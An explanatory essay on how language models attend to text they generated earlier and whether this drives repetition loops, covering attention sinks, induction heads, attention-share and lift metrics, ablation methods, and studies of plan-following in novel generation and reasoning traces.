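# How language models attend to their own earlier output, and what this has to do with repetition loops

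## How a language model reads the text it has already written

A repetition loop occurs when a language model gets stuck repeating the same span of text, often until it reaches the limit on output length. The span may be a word, a heading, a list item or a whole paragraph. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family to list the 88 officially recognised constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct. Entries 48 to 88 were all Volans, a real constellation, while the entry numbers kept increasing. Seven of the eight runs with this prompt ended in a loop.

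By entry 60, the model's context already contained a dozen copies of the name, all written by the model. Did those copies make the next one more likely? Would a dozen copies typed by the user have had the same effect?

### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives probabilities. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) writes the step compactly as

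$$\mathbf{z}_t = f(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}_{<t})$$

where **z** holds the logits at step *t*, **x** is the prompt and **y** with the subscript *<t* is everything the model has generated so far. That second part is the self-written text. The cycle stops when the model produces a special end token or hits the length limit.

Each token a language model chooses changes the probability distribution for every later token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, imagines a model that has produced "The main reason is" twice. The model's next prediction depends on text that already contains the repeat, and nothing in the procedure checks the paragraph for repetition.

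The decoding rule also matters here. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, which sharpens the distribution if the constant is below 1 and flattens it if above 1. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then draws at random from them.

Top-p sampling can leave only one token to choose from, which Chen and Wang (2026) call a lock in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. With *p* at 0.9, this happens when a token's probability reaches 0.9, or about 0.82 if the software first applies a temperature of 0.7. Loops can also occur without locks. With a temperature of 0.6 and no tokens thrown away, the model Qwen3-4B still looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 generations of structured text, compared with 59 under its standard settings. Raising the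 temperature to 1 reduced the number to 24. Decoding can therefore prevent the model from leaving a loop, but much of the tendency to loop is already in the model's own probabilities.

### Attention, step by step

Attention is the part of the model that lets earlier tokens directly influence the next one. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the Transformer around it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and nearly all current language models derive from that design.

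The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and supplies information about the token's position. An attention head then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that is doing the reading. The head compares it with the key of each token it may read, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it takes in. The weight that position *t* gives to token *j* is

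$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where *d_k* is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum runs only over positions up to *t*, because a mask hides everything later.

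Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices, followed by a small network that processes every position separately. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per attention block and stacks of six layers; large models today have far more of both. Each layer adds its results to the vector it received, so heads in later layers compute their queries and keys from vectors that include the results of earlier layers. The model computes the logits for the next token from the final vector at the last position.

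Because of the mask, later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones, so programs store these keys and values in a KV cache. At each step, the model computes a query, key and value for only the newest token. It reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens, including those it wrote itself, from the cache.

### One channel for prompt and output

The 2017 Transformer was a translation system that used separate attention blocks for the source sentence and the translation so far. Most of today's language models instead put the prompt and output in one sequence and use the same matrices to turn both into queries, keys and values. Standard attention has no separate channel for text the model wrote and no flag that distinguishes sampled tokens from typed ones. If an experimenter pastes in exactly the tokens that a model would have generated, at the same positions, the model computes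 the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences.

Chen and Wang's method depends on this. They wrote the repeated sentences into the text themselves, ran the model over it once, and used the model's probabilities to calculate how often a loop should survive. As a check, they then let a model sample freely. The loop survived at a rate of 0.789 ± 0.013, compared with the calculated 0.786.

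A language model reads all text through the same mechanism but can still treat parts of it differently. Chat software wraps each message in markers that name its role, such as user, system or assistant, and these markers are tokens too. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical messages under each of the three roles in 25 open models. In 13 of them, the internal vectors distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Only seven models, all among those 13, recognised "their own" messages when asked who had written them.

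Role labels can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model for an audit. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when an exact copy also appeared in a block labelled as system memory. The second copy may have contributed to this gain, and the paper's controls on another model suggest that part of the gain comes from having any visible boundary around the text. Both this experiment and Li and colleagues' vary the text's label but not its author, since Li and colleagues did not require the model to have generated its "own" message, and Chen and colleagues inserted the claim themselves.

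Position and style also distinguish a model's own text from the rest of the context. It comes after the prompt, so it makes up most of the recent context in a long answer. It is also unusually predictable. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that the continuation of generated text comes from a process that fits it to whatever is already there. In human prose, a word has to fit a continuation that does not adapt to it.

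### Attention sinks

A high attention weight often doesn't mean that a token matters. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to it, and in most trained models the unneeded weight goes to the first token, which is frequently a start marker with no content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention averaged over all layers and 83% in one layer.

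*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the sink as a dumping ground for attention a head doesn't need. The model still depends on the sink. When Xiao and colleagues removed the first few tokens from the cache of a model generating a long stream of text, the output collapsed. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks protect the model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging across layers blends the tokens' vectors until they are no longer distinct.

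Sinks complicate the study of loops because repetition can produce a similar attention pattern. When a token appears many times in a row, the copies draw high attention, much as the first token in the context does. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces both effects to unusually large internal vectors produced by a small set of neurons. High attention on repeated text may therefore indicate either copying or a sink.

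### Induction heads

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in detail in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If token A appeared earlier, followed by token B, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again ([A][B] ... [A] → [B]).

Suppose a model, for which each word is one token, has written the heading "Checking the result", followed by a few lines of working, and now begins another heading with "Checking". Two attention heads in different layers can lead it to repeat the old heading. The earlier head has already copied into each position some information about the preceding token, so the vector at "the" in the old heading contains information about "Checking". The later head, called the induction head, forms a query at the new "Checking" that matches this information. It therefore attends to the old "the"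 and raises the logit for "the" as the next token. If the decoding rule picks "the", the same process then raises the logit for "result". The context may contain many other instances of "the", but an induction head can match on several recent tokens, so it can pick out the one that follows "Checking". After the heading, the same process can go on to copy the first line of the old working.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The definition applies whether the earlier occurrence was in the prompt or in the model's own output.

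Copying what followed a word earlier in the text can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter" for the first time. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there during the phase of training in which induction heads form.

It is less certain how far this applies to large chat models. For small models made only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues have strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the learning from context, partly because they could switch the heads off. They rate their evidence for large models as medium and mainly correlational. They suspect that large models also contain a looser version of the circuit, which matches tokens that are similar to A and B rather than identical. Such a circuit could in principle help sustain repetition even when the wording changes.

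The literal rule doesn't fully explain the constellation list. At entry 49, the previous token is a full stop after a number, and the earlier full stops of that kind are followed by 48 names, nearly all different, so matching alone doesn't explain why the model would prefer Volans. By entry 80, at least 32 of the 79 earlier entries are Volans, which makes the preference easy to explain. An induction head would therefore explain why the loop continued far better than why it started. The literal rule also doesn't explain why the numbers kept increasing, since a purely literal copier would have repeated "48" along with the name.

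### What counts as a loop

A verbatim loop repeats the same tokens, but researchers use different thresholds for what counts as one. Chen and Wang require a span of at least four tokens that occurs at least five times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens in total. By that standard, they found 233 loops in 1,780 generations with standard settings. They would have found 309 with thresholds of three repetitions and 30 tokens, and 169 with ten repetitions and 150 tokens. The Volans list is close to a verbatim loop, with only a counter changing between repetitions.

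A semantic loop repeats the same content in different words. Lazaridis and colleagues saw bigger Gemma models, when allowed longer outputs, produce thousands of tokens about the title of one television episode, proposing it, rejecting it and starting over. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) find that semantic repetition comes before verbatim repetition in the reasoning models they examined. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tell their labellers not to count a derivation as a loop if the model redoes it in different words, "however unproductive". *Right On Q* may therefore exclude output that *Circular Reasoning* treats as an early loop.

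Some tasks require repetition. A song has a refrain, a table has recurring field names, and a report may use the same heading in every chapter. When Chen and Wang asked two models to repeat given texts verbatim, the models succeeded in 95% and 91% of attempts. With DRY, a widely used penalty on repeated sequences, their success rates fell to 10% and 12%. Unwanted loops were also more common when prompts asked for structured text. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its outputs on prompts for lists, tables, logs and similar formats, compared with 0% on prompts for prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 16% and 7%.

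### The feedback hypothesis

These parts suggest a cycle. When a span of text repeats, the model attends to the earlier copies and becomes more likely to copy them, and each repetition adds another copy to attend to. Several papers describe versions of this cycle. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) holds that the model's own output reinforces a loop once it has begun, and *LoopGuard* (2026) describes a repetitive state that sustains itself and is hard to escape. In Duan and colleagues' account, attention heads favour sinks and recent tokens, so once the recent text is repetitive, the model has little else to draw on.

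The cycle is plausible because copies can gain influence through their number alone. Suppose a head scores one matching token at 4 and a thousand other tokens at 0. The match gets about 5% of the weight. If there are ten matches, each scored at 4, and the same thousand others, the matches together get about 35%. Real scores vary with position and context, so this is only an illustration.

The feedback hypothesis is plausible but not established. Attention might collect on the copies because they are there, while the loop is driven by something else, such as a fact the model cannot recall or one of the more mundane causes on Raschka's list, like repetitive training data or a faulty chat template. Measuring attention during a loop cannot settle this, so experiments need to change the attention or the copies and check whether the loop continues. Identical tokens in identical positions give identical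 probabilities, so whether the model wrote the text can matter only through cues in the context, such as a role marker or the predictable style of generated text. If these cues have no effect, the feedback hypothesis is about repetition, and the model's authorship only explains how the copies got into the context.

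## Measuring how much attention goes to earlier output

Measurements of how much attention one head gives a heading at a single step can come out as 12%, 20%, or 33 times an even share, depending on the formula. An attention figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula the researchers used.

### Attention share

The basic measure adds up weights. If *R* is a region of the context, such as a heading or a repeated span, its attention share at step *t* is

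$$A_t(R) = \sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{t,j}$$

where α is the attention weight defined earlier. Take a head that reads a context of 1,000 tokens. Four tokens are sinks with a combined weight of 0.40. Six tokens form a heading that the model wrote earlier, and together they get 0.12. The other 990 share the remaining 0.48. The heading's attention share is 0.12.

A long region can collect a large share from tiny weights, so some researchers divide by length. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, wanted to train reasoning models to leave out redundant steps. They scored each reasoning step *s* by the attention it received while the model wrote its final answer *F*:

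$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{m \in F}\sum_{n \in s} \alpha_{m,n}$$

They compared the score with the length of the answer divided by the length of the whole response, and lowered this ratio for hard questions. Before that adjustment, the ratio equals the attention each token in the response would receive if the answer's attention were spread evenly over the response.

A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and the easiest way to summarize their attention in one number is to average it. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for finding the passages in a prompt that led to an output, averages the weights over all heads, layers and output tokens. Such an average can hide the heads that matter. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads, as it chose diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries. Disabling eight heads removed 62% of the model's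 preference for the first letter of the code it chose. If eight heads like these gave all their attention to one region of the text and the other 1,592 gave it 1%, the average would be only about 1.5%.

Heads also differ in what they attend to. In one of the models that Nie and colleagues tested, the best head scored essential steps above redundant ones in 95% of pairs, while most heads did no better than chance. Averaging over generation steps causes the same problem as averaging over heads, because a head may attend to an earlier heading only when the model starts the next one. Saha Roy therefore measured attention only at the tokens where the model chose part of a code.

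### Taking out the sinks

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B directed their attention in passages from four novels. Sinks took 60% of it, and 84% in one early layer. To see how a head divides the rest, researchers drop the set of sinks *S* and rescale:

$$A'_t(R) = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{t,j}}{1 - \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{t,j}}$$

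The heading in the example now has a share of 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20. The correction matters most for comparisons. If the sinks' weight fell from 0.40 to 0.10 later in the output, and the head divided the rest in the same proportions, the heading's raw share would rise from 0.12 to 0.18. Raw shares are also hard to compare between models, because several newer designs have weaker sinks, as *ValueDiff* (2026) notes.

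Rescaling can make a tiny amount of attention look large, though. If a head puts 0.98 of its weight on sinks and 0.01 on a heading, the heading's rescaled share is 50%, even though the head took in almost nothing from it. Oskin counts a head as abstaining when at least 90% of its attention goes to sinks. A quarter of the heads abstained on more than a fifth of the tokens, so a study that rescales should also report abstentions.

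Researchers must also decide which tokens to count as attention sinks. Oskin excluded the start marker, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any token that took more than 5% of the attention in its passage. These exclusions are sensible for novels, but in a study of loops they could remove the tokens the study is meant to measure. Newlines separate headings and list items, and copies of a repeated token can draw sink-like attention.

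### Lift

Lift divides a region's share by the share one would expect. In the simplest version, the expected share is the region's fraction of the tokens:

$$L(R) = \frac{A'(R)}{|R|/N}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens left after removing the sinks. The heading makes up 6 of 996 tokens, or 0.6%, and gets 20% of the attention, so its lift is about 33. With this kind of measure, Saha Roy found attention heads with a lift of up to 9.4 on the part of the code list the model was about to choose from.

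The trouble is that no head spreads its attention evenly to begin with. In Oskin's count, about half of the attention outside the sinks stayed within the nearest 64 tokens. Recent text therefore has a high lift simply for being recent, and a model's latest output is always recent. Oskin's own version of lift corrects for this by comparing each weight with the head's mean weight at the same distance:

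$$L_{t,j} = \frac{\alpha_{t,j}}{\bar{\alpha}(t-j)}$$

Using this baseline, Oskin measured the lift of the tokens that an induction head would attend to. Averaged over all heads, it was 1.7 when only the current token matched the earlier text, 3.8 when the last two tokens matched, and 4.6 when three or more did. In one head, it rose from about 21 with one matching token to 176 with two.

These passages came from published novels, and repeated wording drew extra attention even though the model had written none of it. Ordinary copying heads would produce a lift above 1 on a repeated span anyway, so the lift can't show that a model treats its own text specially. When researchers apply the method to loops, they have to use text that doesn't loop to compute the mean weight at each distance. In a loop, every distance already contains repeated text, so a baseline computed from it would absorb much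 of the effect.

### How spread out the attention is

Lift describes one region. To describe the whole distribution, researchers can use its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

where *a* stands for the weights after any rescaling. Entropy is easier to read as exp(*H*), the effective number of tokens. A head that divides its attention evenly among 50 tokens has an effective number of 50, and a head that reads a single token has an effective number of 1.

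In the example, each heading token has a rescaled weight of 0.0333 and each of the other 990 has 0.00081. This gives an entropy of 6.38 and an effective number of about 588. The head can therefore give a heading 33 times its even share and still spread its attention widely, because 80% of the attention remains on the other tokens. Including the sinks would reduce the effective number to 157 and make the head look far more selective.

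The effective number depends on the formula used. Another common definition, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 137 for the same rescaled head, because squaring makes the many tiny weights count for less. Neither formula identifies which tokens receive the attention. The result also depends on whether the heads are averaged before or after the effective number is calculated. If 40 heads each attend to a single, different token, every head has an effective number of 1, but their averaged attention has an effective number of 40.

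Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, wanted to find heads that single out a few sentences in a long chain of reasoning. For each head, they averaged the token weights between every pair of sentences. They then gave each sentence *j* a score *v*, the mean attention it received from later sentences at least four places away, and calculated the kurtosis of the *n* scores. Kurtosis measures how much a distribution owes to rare extreme values:

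$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j - \bar{v})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j - \bar{v})^2\right)^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. The ranking was fairly stable in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, where kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with kurtosis on the other half.

Kurtosis works well when a head favours few sentences, but poorly when it favours many. If 99 of 100 sentences get equal attention and one gets more, the kurtosis is 98, whether that one gets twice as much as each of the others or 200 times as much. If 30 of the 100 are equally favoured, as they might be if the model had written one sentence 30 times, the kurtosis falls to 1.8, less than that of a normal distribution. In a loop, the head that attends most to the repeated sentence could therefore have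 one of the lowest scores.

A sentence's position also affects its score. A late sentence competes with more earlier text for attention, which lowers its score, but the sentences that attend to it are closer on average, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for the two effects to cancel out. In exploratory checks, they found no sign that either effect undermined their findings, and their only correction was to leave out the nearest sentences.

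### Repeated text raises its own share

These problems are most serious in a loop, because the region being measured keeps growing. A 20-token span repeated 30 times fills 600 tokens, or 60% of a 1,000-token context. A head that spread its attention evenly over the context would give the repeated text 60% of it. That share would rise steadily as the loop went on, and someone who plotted it might wrongly conclude that the head was becoming fixated.

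The table below starts with 400 tokens of ordinary text and adds copies of the span. The first column of shares assumes attention is spread evenly over all tokens. The second assumes a head that always gives each token in the span five times the weight of a token outside it. Both columns assume there are no attention sinks.

| Copies of the span | Share with even attention | Share with a fivefold preference | Lift of the second head |
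|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 56% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 33% | 71% | 2.1 |
| 30 | 60% | 88% | 1.5 |

The second head never changes its behaviour, yet its share rises from 20% to 88% while its lift falls from 4.2 to 1.5. Lift has to fall, since no share can exceed 100% and the expected share keeps growing. With the span at 60% of the context, the highest possible lift is 1.67. A better measure for loops is the mean weight of a token inside the region divided by the mean weight of a token outside it:

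$$\rho(R) = \frac{A(R)\,/\,|R|}{(1 - A(R))\,/\,(N - |R|)}$$

For the second head, this ratio is 5 in every row. A rising ratio would mean that the head is weighting the span more heavily, beyond the effect of having more copies.

Distance can still distort the ratio. After four copies, the loop fills the nearest 80 tokens but only a sixth of the context. A head that kept about half of its attention within the nearest 64 tokens, the average in Oskin's count, would give the loop a lift of about 3 even if it didn't respond to the repetition. The fairest comparison is with non-repeating text of the same length in the same position.

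Long plans raise the same issue on a smaller scale. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which about half of the attention from a chapter goes to earlier components, but the plan alone fills 43% of the median training book.

### The size of what a head takes in

What a head adds to the model's working vector depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, and some value vectors are much longer than others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position *i* as

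$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where *f(x)* is the value vector after the matrix that carries it back into the main vector. They proposed measuring the length of each term, ‖α *f(x)*‖, in place of α alone.

They tried this on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Its heads gave large weights to separator tokens, which carry no content, but the vectors of those tokens were short. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. *KVCompose* (2025) found that the lengths of value vectors in a more recent model differed by a factor of up to about 100, so two tokens with equal weights can contribute very different amounts.

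If the sinks in the earlier example have value vectors one-twentieth as long as those of the other tokens, their contribution shrinks from 0.40 to 0.02, and the heading accounts for 0.12 of a total of 0.62, or 19%. This is nearly the same as the 20% obtained by removing the sinks, but weighting by vector length doesn't require a rule for deciding which tokens are sinks.

Multiplying attention weight by value length can also mislead. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) uses this product to decide which tokens to delete from the KV cache. Sinks score very low, which suggests they can be deleted, but deleting them would shift their weight to other tokens and damage the output. The measure also ignores the direction of the value vectors. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, or a later layer may not use the direction they point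 in.

### Is attention an explanation?

The argument over whether attention weights explain a model's output began with simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They first compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word. The rank correlations were around 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and around 0.1 for newsgroup posts. They then looked for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the model had attended to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason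 for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but rejected the second argument. They pointed out that a trained part of the model computes the weights, while Jain and Wallace had overwritten them one text at a time without producing a model that would compute the alternatives itself. An explanation isn't wrong just because another could exist. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, making the weights uniform lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so scrambling them could have had little effect.

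They also tested whether the attention weights carry useful information outside the model that produced them, by giving the weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position, finding that attention noisily predicts a word's importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". This seems right, and today's models call for more caution than the classifiers of 2019 because dozens of layers lie between most attention weights and the output.

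Jain and Wallace's objection applies especially strongly to repeated text. If the context contains 30 copies of a sentence, the copies probably have similar value vectors, so a head could move its attention from the first ten copies to the last ten and produce almost the same output. An attention map can therefore single out particular copies even when the choice of copies makes little difference to the output.

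Heavy attention to a token, such as a punctuation mark, may be a way of reading information about the text before it rather than the token itself. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts with several random strings of equal length. The model stored the length of each string in the vector at its closing delimiter. When they replaced the vectors at two delimiters with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end early.

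A word in the prompt can also influence the newest token indirectly, through text the model has already written. Suppose the newest token gives 5% of its attention to a word in the prompt and 50% to a heading the model wrote, and the model drew 60% of that heading from the same word. Counting both routes, the word's influence is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) adds up such paths through the generated text. The prompt can therefore have a strong indirect influence even when a large share of attention goes to the model's own output.

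### What ablation and patching add

To find out whether a head affects the output, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they remove the head's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and measure what changes. In patching, they copy internal values from one run of the model into another and check whether the second run then behaves like the first. They can also leave the head in place and block its attention to chosen tokens.

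These methods often give different results from the weights. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) compared the two in a model that learns how much to draw on the outputs of its earlier layers. One source had less than half the average weight of another, but removing it had five times the effect. A third had a weight of nearly 0.1, but removing it had no detectable effect. These weights connect layers rather than tokens, but average attention weights between tokens can mislead in the same way. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much a sentence mattered to later ones by having the model rewrite its reasoning from that sentence onwards. The results correlated only weakly (0.22) with the attention between sentences from receiver heads.

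Saha Roy combines these measurements. Qwen3-14B sometimes wrote a code that resembled one it had named earlier in its reasoning. At the character where the two codes diverged, one head gave 33% of its attention to the earlier mentions, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking this attention removed the head's entire effect on the choice, while blocking attention to matched tokens elsewhere removed none of it. Copying the outputs of eight heads into another patient's case restored 69% of the original preference, while copying those of eight random heads restored none. This is good evidence that a model uses text it wrote itself, though it might have used the same code as readily if a user had typed it.

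Interventions can mislead too. A common programming mistake is to zero part of the attention layer's output after the model has mixed the heads together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this method with a correct one on a copying task. The results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues that even a correct ablation can understate a head's role if backup components take over, and that patching can overstate it. Bogdan and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy on maths problems after removing 128 of their model's 1,920 heads, whichever heads they chose. When they removed 512, accuracy fell from 64% to 28% without the receiver heads, and to 37% without control heads from the same layers, most of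 them chosen at random. Most of the damage therefore came from losing a quarter of the heads, but without the control group it would have looked like an effect specific to receiver heads.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, in every head and layer, and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. This isolates a sentence's direct effect on later text, but the model was not trained with attention blocked this way, so some of the change may come from the unfamiliar blocking rather than the loss of the sentence.

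The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the choice of intervention. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* recommends log-probabilities over accuracy, since accuracy can stay the same while the model's confidence changes a lot. Loop counts have the same weakness. Suppose the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.999, and ablating a head lowers it to 0.91. Top-p sampling with *p* at 0.9 would still always pick that token, so the loop would continue. A count of loops would show no effect, even though the combined probability of all other tokens had risen from 0.001 to 0.09.

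## Attention to self-written headings, plans and reasoning steps

Language models often copy their own earlier text even when nothing is wrong. Bogdan and colleagues examined how a reasoning model worked out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first guessed 20. It then converted the number to decimal and got 19, so it redid the conversion, writing out the same four additions almost character for character. After that it wrote "That seems correct", returned to its first guess, considered whether leading zeros count, and gave the right final answer.

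The model wrote the same additions twice and then moved on, though the repetition looks like the start of a loop. Attending to earlier output, or even copying it, does not by itself show that a model is in a loop. Measurements taken during loops need to be compared with the same measurements from ordinary generation.

### Chapters written from a plan

Zierstek and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral to write whole novels. They started with about 6,000 public-domain books and used other language models to summarise each book's scenes, then its chapters, then the whole book. This produced a detailed plan with parts for story arcs, characters, writing style and the rules of the fictional world. The model learned to respond to a user's request by writing the plan first and then the chapters, with a header before each part.

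The team tested whether the chapters drew on the plan by measuring how much of each chapter's attention went to earlier parts of the text and how much went to the chapter itself. In typical runs the split was about even. On average across 128 generated books, later parts kept attending to the request, the book plan, the chapter plans and the character descriptions.

The split varied with layer depth. In one first chapter, the early and late layers attended heavily to earlier components, while the middle layers attended more to the chapter itself. Zierstek and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mainly continue the local text and the others keep access to the plan.

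In a short stretch of another first chapter, the model attended unusually strongly to the "World rules" component, which stores facts about the setting. The attention came mostly from words about factions, their alliances and their rivalries. This is the study's most persuasive example, because attention to the component rose where the story needed those facts. But it is a single case, and the study does not count how often such matches occur.

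### What half of the attention amounts to

The even split is harder to interpret because the study's attention analysis doesn't mention sinks. The first token of the context, where a sink usually forms, comes before the chapter, so attention to it counts towards the earlier text. If a sink there took 40% of all attention, the rest of the request, the plan and any finished chapters would get only 10%, or a sixth of the attention outside the sink. Sinks took 60% in the older Mistral model that Oskin measured, so 40% is not an extreme assumption. Sinks also vary in strength between layers, which could explain some of the differences with depth.

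But a sink at the start can't explain why attention to the world rules jumped when the story turned to factions.

Half is also a small share for the earlier text, given its length. If a chapter begins 50,000 tokens into the book and is 2,000 tokens long so far, the earlier text fills 96% of the context but gets 50% of the attention. Each token in the current chapter therefore gets, on average, 25 times as much attention as each earlier token. A model that mostly attended to nearby text could easily produce these numbers.

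Attention to a plan also doesn't mean that the model follows it. Zierstek and colleagues scored how closely each chapter kept to its own plan, on a seven-point scale that they converted to percentages. The average was 73.1% for the first chapter, 65.4% for the second and 50.8% for the last one they evaluated. They attribute the first drop to the model planning and writing chapter 1 before it plans the others. The later decline is more worrying because, in the later chapter whose attention they plotted, the model still attended strongly to the plan, even though it could also attend to finished chapters. Much of that attention may have had no effect on the text, or the model may have taken in the plan and then written something else, but nobody tested these explanations by blocking the attention.

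The study also can't show that it matters whether a model wrote the plan itself. The plans used in training came from other models and the chapters from human novelists, so the model learned to attend to plans it had not written.

### When a chapter starts to repeat

Zierstek and colleagues trained on texts of up to 262,144 tokens but could not reliably generate books of that length. Long enough outputs eventually fell into what they call an "unrecoverable repetition spiral". They plot the attention for one failed chapter, which began to repeat the same words, phrases or sentence structures. Once the loop began, the split of attention between earlier components and the chapter itself started to oscillate in step with the repeated text.

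They describe the pattern as alternating between continuing the chapter and retrieving information from earlier components. But ordinary text has a similar rhythm. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, studied solutions to school maths problems by Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training. They picked out the heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens and measured how far back these heads attended at each step. The distance rose at the start of each phrase and fell within it.

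If certain words make attention reach further back, a loop that repeats those words at regular intervals will also make attention rise and fall regularly. The loop would then cause the oscillation without any special loop mechanism. The comparison between the two studies is loose, because one measured distance and the other measured shares of components.

Attention sinks could also produce the oscillation. At some words in the repeated passage, there may be a useful match in an earlier copy for a head to attend to. At others there may be no match, and the head may put its weight on the sink, which counts as earlier text. The curve would then swing as the head alternated between copying and attending to the sink, and the plot would look the same as if the head were alternating between the chapter and the plan.

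The example weakens one simple explanation of loops, in which attention collapses onto the recent text and the model stops attending to its plan. Attention to earlier components continued throughout the failure, though this is weaker evidence if much of that attention went to attention sinks. It is also only one example, from an unusual model that the team deliberately trained until its continuations became highly predictable. The plot shows attention changing once the loop emerges, so it offers no evidence that a change in attention came first.

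### Steps that later reasoning returns to

Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, allow a finer comparison. Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 traces from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard maths problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. Another model labelled each sentence by function, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating.

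The receiver heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, gave the most attention to sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but received very little attention. The same three kinds of sentence also received the most attention in a smaller reasoning model based on Llama, though the difference was less visible. A planning sentence is about the closest thing to a heading in this kind of text, because it introduces the work that follows.

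The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, and their scores correlated at 0.60 on average. Randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement is common to heads in general.

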